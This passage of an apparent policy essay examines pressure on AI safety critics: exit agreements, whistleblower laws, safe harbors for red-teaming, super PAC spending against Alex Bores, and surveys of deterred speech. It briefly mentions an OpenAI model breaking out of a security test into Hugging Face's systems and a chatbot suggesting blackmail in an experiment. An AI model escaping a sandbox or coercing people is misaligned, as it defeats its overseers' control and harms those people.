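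The most useful evidence in such cases is how a company treats other people who break the same rule. Timnit Gebru's colleagues made that comparison at Google, and Aschenbrenner argued similarly when he claimed that others had shared similar documents. OpenAI's personnel files would confirm or refute his claim, but they are private.

### A letter, a complaint and a refused brief

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, create an anonymous way to report those concerns to boards and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and protect employees who went public after other channels had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people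 who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter was more about the right to disclose dangers than about particular dangers, so it gave the public little to check. The signatures may be more informative than the text. Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They signed less than two weeks after the company apologised and dropped the exit clause, so they were evidently worried about something else, most likely their jobs.

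Whistleblowers also wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made employees give up the rewards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. This is more serious than the charge that OpenAI banned criticism, because federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC is not known to have ruled on the complaint.

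Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief that the twelve former employees tried to file in Musk's case, explaining in a footnote that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. She had accepted Encode's brief earlier, when the question was whether to halt the restructuring at once. The refusal was an ordinary decision about relevance, and it did little to suppress what the twelve had to say, since the press had already reported Markov's declaration. At least one of them seems to have testified later. Lopatto (2026) describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who is apparently the Rosemary Campbell named in the brief.

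Many former employees spoke more freely after May 2024. That August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. These departures gave people more to talk about, so the end of the exit clause does not explain all of the new openness.

Less is known about current employees. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey, from 2025 or 2026, of whether staff at the frontier developers feel able to raise safety concerns or what happened when they did. Very large numbers of them signed a public letter about the pace of AI development in July 2026, so they are not afraid of all public statements. But signing a letter with a thousand others is less risky than accusing your own manager of hiding a test result.

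### Evaluators who need an account

People outside the companies face a different kind of contract, the terms of service they accept when they use a chatbot. These terms include a usage policy that lists forbidden requests. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help somebody build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the request probably breaks the policy. The company may then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

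*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the risk of losing an account affects research. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects, which often need the same model. Some researchers therefore wait until someone else has tried a kind of test without being penalised. Others study milder problems than the ones they consider most important, or share their findings only with close contacts. Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney while documenting how closely its pictures copied scenes from films.

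This chilling effect may be unintended, since companies write these terms mainly to stop criminals, whose requests may look exactly like a researcher's. The observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are a plausible list of problems but don't show how common each one is. No frontier developer is known to have sued an independent safety evaluator, and closed accounts seem a more realistic worry than lawsuits.

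Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The developer would not take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The developer would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. It could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

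Each promise is much weaker without the other. A researcher who won't be sued still can't test a model without an account. Criminals could pose as researchers, so the proposal gives universities and nonprofits a role in vetting people.

Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have paid invited researchers to break particular safeguards, which gives those researchers permission for those tests. However, some of these programmes require participants to keep their findings confidential, so they help the company fix a flaw but may not inform the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still urged developers and governments to create targeted safe harbors, limited to researchers who follow established good practice so that the protection would not become a general excuse for causing harm.

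### Money and access

Researchers studying a proprietary model may need more than the public product offers, such as access to the model's internal calculations, a version without safeguards, or thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They usually have to ask the developer for these. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its access programmes. Some applicants never receive an answer. The paper acknowledges that understaffing may be the reason, but these applicants cannot rule out that they offended somebody.

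Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji could audit Amazon's facial analysis software as outsiders. An academic whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants or free computing has more to lose from publishing a harsh paper about that developer, perhaps including the salaries of several students. The academic can see that risk without anyone pointing it out, and may choose a safer subject without thinking of it as self-censorship.

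Professional auditors face the same difficulty to a greater degree. Brundage and colleagues, who include several former OpenAI employees, write that developers usually grant access to private information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Readers of the published report can't tell whether the assessor softened a bad result. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. It doesn't establish how often money or access has changed a finding, and nobody else seems to have done so for frontier developers.

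### What protects insiders now

Legislators responded fairly quickly to the 2024 revelations. The Institute for Law & AI credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers with helping to persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed their own whistleblower law. The backlash against the attempt to keep former staff quiet thus helped produce bills to protect people like them, but it did nothing for anyone who had already kept quiet for years.

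California acted first, with SB 53. Its whistleblower terms forbid retaliation and, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out, apply to contracts as well as company rules, so a developer cannot use a non-disparagement agreement to block a protected report. But the terms cover few people, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go considerably further.

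| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| What danger they may report | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
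| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, certain federal officials, certain colleagues | Congress, regulators, supervisors with authority to act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in September 2026 |

The difference in the second row could determine whether a report is protected. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of a security test and get into Hugging Face's systems, as one later did. That employee might honestly have believed that the danger was substantial but been unable to predict 50 casualties. The federal bill would probably protect the employee's report to the government, but SB 53 probably would not.

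The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors, from both parties, but only one sits on that committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons sought faster passage by proposing nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September a coalition that included Encode, FLI and Public Citizen was still asking the Senate to consider whistleblower protections, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Even these groups listed the protections among "other important measures" rather than in their minimum demands.

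The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, wants Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but has proposed amendments. AIWI (2026) lists among the bill's strengths its protection for employees whose concerns are reasonable but mistaken, and its ban on contracts that commit employees to private arbitration before a dispute arises. However, the bill offers whistleblowers no rewards (National Whistleblower Center, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). AI employees can seek protection under existing financial law only if their concern involves a violation of securities rules. Somebody in Kokotajlo's position, with $2 million at stake, would therefore be relying on the right to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation.

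Both laws also protect reports to authorities or colleagues much better than public criticism. An employee who told the attorney general about a dangerous model might be safe, but one who wrote a newspaper article saying the company had become careless would mostly depend on the employer's tolerance. Company policies could fill some of this gap, if employees and outsiders could read them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025, FLI compared seven leading AI companies and found that OpenAI was still the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

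## Public accusations and campaign spending against critics

Pressure through contracts and dismissals is mostly private. Accusations and election ads are public, so anyone can see what the accuser said and often check whether it was true. Critics of the AI companies have mostly faced four charges: that they are fronts for a rival company or a billionaire, that they want rules that would protect their allies from competition, that they spread fear for gain, and that they serve foreign interests. It makes sense to start with whether these charges are true, although a true accusation can still discourage people from speaking and a false one may not.

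### Fronts for a rival

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics. Since then, accusers have more often named Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by the AI industry accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, faced a similar accusation when he ran for Congress in 2026. *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, who helps run the super PAC Leading the Future, said Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic," its investors and their allies.

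In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs that supported Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores also raised about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025 from donors connected to AI safety groups, and $364,000 from employees of major AI companies.

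But "bought" gets the order of events wrong. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced its donation. Like a lot of political money, Anthropic's donation helped a politician who already held the position the donor liked. It might still have made Bores reluctant to vote against Anthropic later, so voters had good reason to want to know about it.

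The charge is weaker against the wider movement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, rejected the idea of a conspiracy led by Musk. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), he said that many advocates were quite critical of Musk's own company, xAI.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that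 smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Anthropic wanted regulation and was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53, the California disclosure law. But the law's main duties fall on large developers, so a startup building an app on another company's model would have little to comply with. Zeff also noted that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. Anthropic may well have expected to benefit from rules it already followed, and may also have sincerely believed in them.

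Sacks was a government official when he wrote this, and he added that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a "foe of the Trump administration." The legal concept of a chilling effect mainly concerns government action, so his posts come closer to it than anything OpenAI did. But he did not threaten Anthropic with a specific penalty, and Anthropic could defend itself much better than a nonprofit with three employees could.

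By September 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI czar but was still advising Trump. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, to discipline AI developers in place of a government approval process. In his view, if the companies thought they should slow down, they could do so without asking for anything in return.

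Sacks repeated the capture charge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for regulating the most advanced models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists its main elements:

- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits
- a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one
- a government power to block training or releases.

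The charge was more plausible this time. Audits and approvals favor companies with large legal departments, and a regulator that can block a model can also protect whoever is already ahead. Yet the pause would hurt the leading company most, at least at first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that same day, so the pause doesn't look like a plot by Anthropic against its main rivals. It could still give all three companies an advantage over newcomers.

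Some of the companies' critics share this worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The charge of regulatory capture is a serious objection to a company's proposal, but it makes much less sense against academics and nonprofits, which have no market share to protect. Sacks has not been careful about this difference, and he has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

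### Fear for gain

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a more careful accusation. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that he respects people who sincerely worry about human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objected to an "anti-AI coalition" that surveys the public to find which messages turn people against AI and then spreads those messages. He cited a large study by a British group that found warnings of extinction mostly failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage were more effective. He also accused big AI companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to block free, open-source competitors.

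Some of the movement's publicity supports him. FLI has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work, according to the Inquirer. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. A single video that it paid a YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder," based on a detail buried in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

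This shows that some advocates choose their words for effect, as nearly everyone in politics does, but not that they are insincere. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. An organisation that wanted only attention or donations would have dropped the subject, yet many advocacy groups still campaign on it. Ng sensibly suggests asking whether a group's position stays consistent or follows whatever is frightening people at the moment.

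The industry's supporters also test messages and pay to promote them. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, has used influencers to spread warnings about China's technological rise. Marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz quoted in Obsolete.

### Foreign interests

In September 2026 a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee planned a hearing on covert foreign influence, including campaigns against American AI and data centres. *House panel to probe foreign ‘Trojan horses’ as Singham scrutiny widens* (Nomani, 2026) described the operations under examination as involving China and Cuba. Singham, named in the headline, is a businessman who funds left-wing groups. Neither the headline nor the summary of the article names an AI safety group, so they don't show that Congress accused any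 of the critics discussed so far, though a witness could have mentioned one.

Opposition to data centres is a different cause from AI safety, though the two share some supporters. A foreign government might promote a local campaign because it likes the result, but people who live near a proposed data centre have their own reasons to object, such as electricity bills and water. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A foreign influence operation is very unlikely to explain such consistent results.

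A milder version of the charge, that critics are helping China by mistake, is much more common. Leading the Future, for example, opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority," along with the people who support them. This is a claim about consequences and a fair subject for debate.

### The claim that founders would go to jail

AI safety groups told Zeff that Silicon Valley's attempts to intimidate them went back at least to 2024, when some venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed, would send startup founders to jail.

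The jail claim had a small basis in fact. Early versions of the bill made developers certify facts about safety under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a founder who honestly misjudged a model's dangers would not have risked prison. Legislators removed the perjury penalty before the final vote. The bill's $100 million threshold also left out nearly every startup. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called the jail claim one of many "misrepresentations" of the bill.

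Misleading people about a bill is bad, but it isn't the same as intimidating the bill's supporters. Startup founders had the most reason to be frightened, and they might then oppose the bill. Its sponsors had to waste time on denials, but nobody told them they would suffer for speaking.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. A Substack user with the alleged attacker's name had written about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. According to the Inquirer, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers."

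PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, has said that the suspect had only slight contact with it. The group has an interest in saying so. But earlier, after an activist's alleged threat put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown, PauseAI and Stop AI, the group to which the activist reportedly belonged, both issued statements against violence of any kind, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

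Lehane's worry is reasonable up to a point. Somebody who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence is justified, so people who warn of this should be clear that violence isn't justified. But a post about a book is weak evidence that the book caused a crime, and most people who read frightening books don't attack anyone. Blaming a whole movement can also harm members who have done nothing wrong, because a charity's donors or a professor's employer might not look closely at who said what. Lehane had good reason to be angry after an attack on his boss's home, so his remarks are poor evidence that he wanted critics to be quiet.

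### Leaders who asked for anonymity

The best evidence that public accusations and subpoenas frightened people is from October 2025, the month of Sacks's post and Nathan Calvin's thread about OpenAI's subpoena. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted that month would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. He concluded that Sacks and OpenAI had scared several advocates, intentionally or not.

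This is better evidence than a critic's general complaint about intimidation, because these people changed how they spoke and gave fear as the reason. It fits the definition of a chilling effect, though a mild one, since they still talked to a reporter. But when an unnamed "prominent AI safety leader" told Zeff of a growing split between OpenAI's researchers and its government affairs team, readers could not judge how much that person was in a position to know.

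Zeff doesn't say how many leaders he contacted, how many asked for anonymity, or how that compares with an ordinary month. People in politics often ask reporters not to name them, and so did a source on the industry's side who later described Leading the Future's plans to Politico. The subpoenas and Sacks's posts came too close together to tell which worried the leaders more, but the subpoenas seem likelier, since a nonprofit that has just watched seven others receive legal demands has something specific to fear.

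### How Leading the Future works

Campaign spending puts more pressure on politicians than on nonprofits. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Fortune (2025) reported that it would also help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI.

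Vlasto, who used to work for Democrats, runs the group with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. It passes money to a Democratic super PAC, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. In the first quarter of 2026 it gave $5 million to each and $3 million to a committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The model is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting an enormous amount of money, punishing candidates who want stricter rules, and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake targeted Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and Brown lost. A group like this doesn't have to attack many people, because if politicians believe it can end a career, most of them will avoid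 the subject without the group spending any money against them. Robert Maxwell's reputation for suing similarly discouraged journalists who had never heard from his lawyers.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, required major AI companies to run safety checks and publish the results. It covered catastrophes, meaning more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Bores dropped a requirement for outside audits after the industry objected. In November 2025 Leading the Future nevertheless made him its first target, promising to spend "millions" against him and soon afterwards raising that to at least $10 million, according to Bores (2026).

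*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) describes the group's first two ads. The first attacked the RAISE Act and showed the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit, which Vlasto cheerfully admitted to putting him in. The second, released six weeks later, ignored AI and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sold technology to the federal immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had quit over it. The ad left out that Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto explained the choice by saying that in any race "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective."

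Supporters of AI regulation responded with more money than Leading the Future had spent. The totals below combine several counts, which differ slightly.

| Who spent | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| All pro-safety committees | For Bores | $19.26 million |
| Public First's share of that | For Bores | $12 million to $15 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

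The first two figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* and the last from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Larsen's own committee, You Can Push Back, had spent nearly $2 million by the day before the vote. Progressive groups financed another committee, the Guardrails Alliance, which began with a $250,000 ad purchase.

Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, with 35.0 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 percent. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Lasher told the two big AI companies in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the super PAC might have done better to support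 Bores.

The attack ads probably helped Bores at first. Calvin, whose group Encode supports stricter rules, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By May he was two points behind Lasher in an Emerson College poll, and his campaign had only just bought its first ad. The campaign's own polling found that voters who had heard negative information about him were more likely to support him, but it had an incentive to release that result. Public First's affiliates had also been running ads for Bores since February, which may explain some of his rise. The attacks made him better known, but it's hard to say how many votes they won or lost him. Lasher also had Bloomberg's money and the retiring congressman's support, so he might have won without the attack ads.

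### Whether the spending was meant to deter, and whether it did

The purpose of this campaign is much clearer than that of OpenAI's subpoenas. When Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Bores, it also warned other politicians. It promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who in its view played political games with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians." Adam Billen of Encode went further and said the group's goal was to "scare other legislators into submission."

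Leading the Future says it favours regulation but wants Congress to set one national standard. Vlasto told CNBC that the group didn't oppose all state laws and had supported the RAISE Act in the weaker form that New York's governor signed. This is a real policy position, and political groups routinely oppose candidates who disagree with them. The group was trying to stop politicians from passing certain laws, and silencing them would have been at most a way to do so.

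Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, belongs to a group of about 20 state legislators who work on technology and keep in touch. "It's terrifying," she said early in 2026, and she said they were all pretty nervous. But she was willing to be quoted by name, and she said the pressure had made them want to help one another. In Utah, Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and denounced super PAC money in his campaign. He won his race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

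Politicians who quietly decided against writing an AI bill would not appear in any of these reports, and nobody has counted them. A candidate in a small state also has little reason to take comfort from Bores, who lost despite $19 million of help.

The threat became less believable as the year went on. A person familiar with Leading the Future's plans told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack anyone else on the same scale. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, through two linked super PACs, to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Piper (2026) had already argued in June, in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super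 PAC*, that the cryptocurrency method didn't work for AI. This is probably because, as Bores said, few people outside the industry think about cryptocurrency, while everyone is thinking about AI.

Public First was also using its spending to signal that politicians who supported regulation could expect help, and it could use the same money against those who opposed it. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks this spending, predicted before the primary that whichever side won would use the victory as "sort of a threat towards other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

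### Rebuttal and intimidation

Sacks and Vlasto could fairly reply that they are doing what their critics do. Karpf questioned Amodei's commercial motives. Public First said in an ad that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy a seat in Congress. Public Citizen calls groups like Leading the Future "corporate supremacist." Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who worked with Bores on the RAISE Act, said technology lobbyists "will lie through their teeth."

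Questions about motive are also useful. Most voters can't check a technical claim about AI, so they reasonably want to know who is paying the person making it. A rule against such questions would probably protect AI companies more than their critics, because so much of the criticism is about the companies' motives.

A better way to distinguish intimidation from rebuttal is by what the critic stands to lose. Even a harsh rebuttal risks only the critic's argument and reputation, while intimidation threatens something else, such as their job, savings or legal safety, which they can protect by keeping quiet. As with the subpoenas, there must also be evidence that the purpose was to silence the critic.

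Ng's letter and Sacks's case for product liability are plainly rebuttals. Vlasto's "bought and sold" accusation was unfair, but Bores could answer it and voters could look up the donations. Sacks's posts of October 2025 are harder to classify because he worked in the White House, and a company might reasonably wonder how being a "foe" of the administration would hurt it. Lehane could have fairly criticised particular statements that encouraged violence, but he accused "doomers" in general, and a peaceful critic can avoid that charge only by leaving the movement or saying less.

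Leading the Future's campaign comes closest to intimidation. The group announced a large penalty in advance, told other politicians how to avoid it, and attacked Bores over a job that had nothing to do with AI safety. But voters imposed the penalty, and they were free to ignore the ads. Politicians also choose to face opponents in a way that researchers and small charities don't. The group was trying to deter legislation, but its campaign would also have deterred speech wherever a candidate decided it was safest not to mention AI.

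Bores made a legal threat of his own when he sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter claiming that the Palantir ad contained false statements about his work. A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars could ignore the letter or easily afford lawyers to answer it. If OpenAI sent Tyler Johnston a similar letter about one of The Midas Project's reports, he would have to consider whether his group could survive a lawsuit, even if the report was entirely true.

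## Surveys and statistical studies of deterred speech

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety critics about whether they have dropped a report for fear of a lawsuit. The closest surveys cover people in neighbouring fields whose work also brings them into conflict with large companies, chiefly security researchers, journalists and academics who study social media. Other researchers have looked for deterrence in records of what people read, wrote and published, which doesn't rely on people reporting their own fear.

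### Security researchers and journalists

Security researchers look for software flaws and for private data that companies have left exposed, and many publish what they find. A company may respond with thanks or with a lawyer's letter. In *Under Pressure*, Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked security researchers, and journalists who cover the field, what threats they had received and what they did next. ("Dissent Doe" is the pen name of a journalist at DataBreaches.net.) They ran the questionnaire online from December 20, 2025 to January 18, 2026 and advertised it on their own sites and on social media. The 112 respondents were 90 researchers and 22 journalists.

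Dissent Doe and Whittaker give several figures for how many respondents had received a legal threat. They report half of all respondents in their summary, 69 percent of "survey respondents" further on, and then 52 percent of researchers and 55 percent of journalists. These figures are consistent if the 69 percent covers only the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind. Sixty-nine percent of 86 is 59 people, which matches the combined total of 47 researchers (52 percent) and 12 journalists (55 percent). That is 53 percent of the whole sample, so 69 percent is too high a figure for all respondents.

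Of those 59 people, 37 (63 percent) had never retracted or changed their work because of a legal threat. Yet 49 of the 112 respondents (44 percent) said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. The two figures measure different things. The first describes what people did after receiving a legal threat. The second covers all respondents, including those who had never received a threat, and includes threats from criminals as well as lawyers. It also includes decisions people made before there was anything to retract, so a researcher who refused to take down one report but was then afraid to start the next could be counted in both figures.

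Twenty-two people had given way to a legal threat at least once. At least 27 others had never done so but said that fear had affected their work. Some respondents had decided not to pursue a story, and others had published under their organisation's name. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." One journalist had never received a threat from a criminal but still avoided writing about certain entities for fear of retaliation.

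The 63 percent still leaves more than a third of these people who had given way. But 25 of the 59 had received at least three legal threats, and the question was whether they had *ever* given way, so a single threat probably succeeded less often. Some may also have retracted a claim because it was wrong, which Schauer would not have counted as chilling.

Legal threats seem to have been more effective than threats from criminals at getting researchers to change or withdraw their work. Among researchers whom criminals had threatened, 85 percent left their work unchanged, although some of them had received death threats. This may be because most of the threats of violence weren't believable. Only six of the 25 people who had received one thought it credible, whereas a company that threatens to sue can easily do so. After legal threats, some employers decided on a retraction to avoid going to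 court, and some people retracted because they had no employer or lawyer to back them. The one-line model of a critic's decision predicts this, since the cost of a legal demand to the critic depends so much on who pays the legal fees.

The survey is less helpful about subpoenas. Roughly ten of the 59 had received a subpoena or a demand for information, and about five had faced a lawsuit. Dissent Doe and Whittaker don't report separately how those ten responded, which would be the most useful comparison with the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. The fear question also doesn't distinguish people who once softened a sentence from people who abandoned a whole subject, and those who had left the field altogether probably never saw the survey.

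### Ninety-one researchers, not five hundred

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research is a membership group for people who study how technology affects society. In September 2025 it published a report whose most quoted finding is that nearly 70 percent of respondents had faced threats to their safety or security. AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, the coalition's announcement to a mailing list for internet researchers, gives that figure but not the number of respondents.

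Sources disagree about how many researchers were surveyed. CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, from a coalition against climate disinformation, describes interviews, surveys and case studies from "nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries." Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, reports 91 survey respondents. Samuel is the better source because he writes of the researchers "we surveyed" and so apparently helped with the work. The larger number is almost certainly the coalition's membership, because TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research* describes the coalition itself as having "nearly 500 members across 45 countries." The 70 percent figure therefore represents about 63 people.

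The Coalition for Independent Technology Research describes its report *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) as "woven from the voices of Coalition members," who are not a cross-section of technology researchers. The coalition helps researchers who face harassment, so some members may well have joined because they had been harassed.

It is also hard to tell how much of this danger came from companies. The coalition counts threats from political actors as well as the technology industry, and its respondents live on six continents. Samuel's examples include spyware aimed at Palestinians who study digital rights and police in Venezuela confiscating researchers' computers. He also writes of safety "concerns," while the announcement refers to "threats," and people can have concerns without being threatened. Under either wording, the 70 percent figure measures pressure or worry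 about it, not how many people kept quiet.

More of the respondents complained about funding, which 85 percent called their biggest challenge. Sixty percent had trouble getting data. A nervous funder can end a project even when the researcher is not afraid. Samuel adds that some foundations had backed away from research on how platforms govern themselves because they now found it too "controversial." Tyler Johnston had heard something similar about The Midas Project in 2024.

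### How volunteers can distort a survey

Both surveys depended on volunteers, and people who have received threats may be more or less willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about them. Suppose that a share *p* of some group has received threats, that a fraction *a* of those people answer a survey, and that a fraction *b* of everyone else does. The share of respondents who report threats is then

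s = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This equals *p* only if *a* and *b* are equal. The table applies the formula to an invented association of 500 researchers, in two situations that produce the same survey result.

| | Threatened people are keen to answer | Threatened people are wary of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have received threats | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
| How many of them answer | 60 (30%) | 60 (15%) |
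| Members who have not | 300 | 100 |
| How many of them answer | 30 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Share of respondents reporting threats | 67% | 67% |

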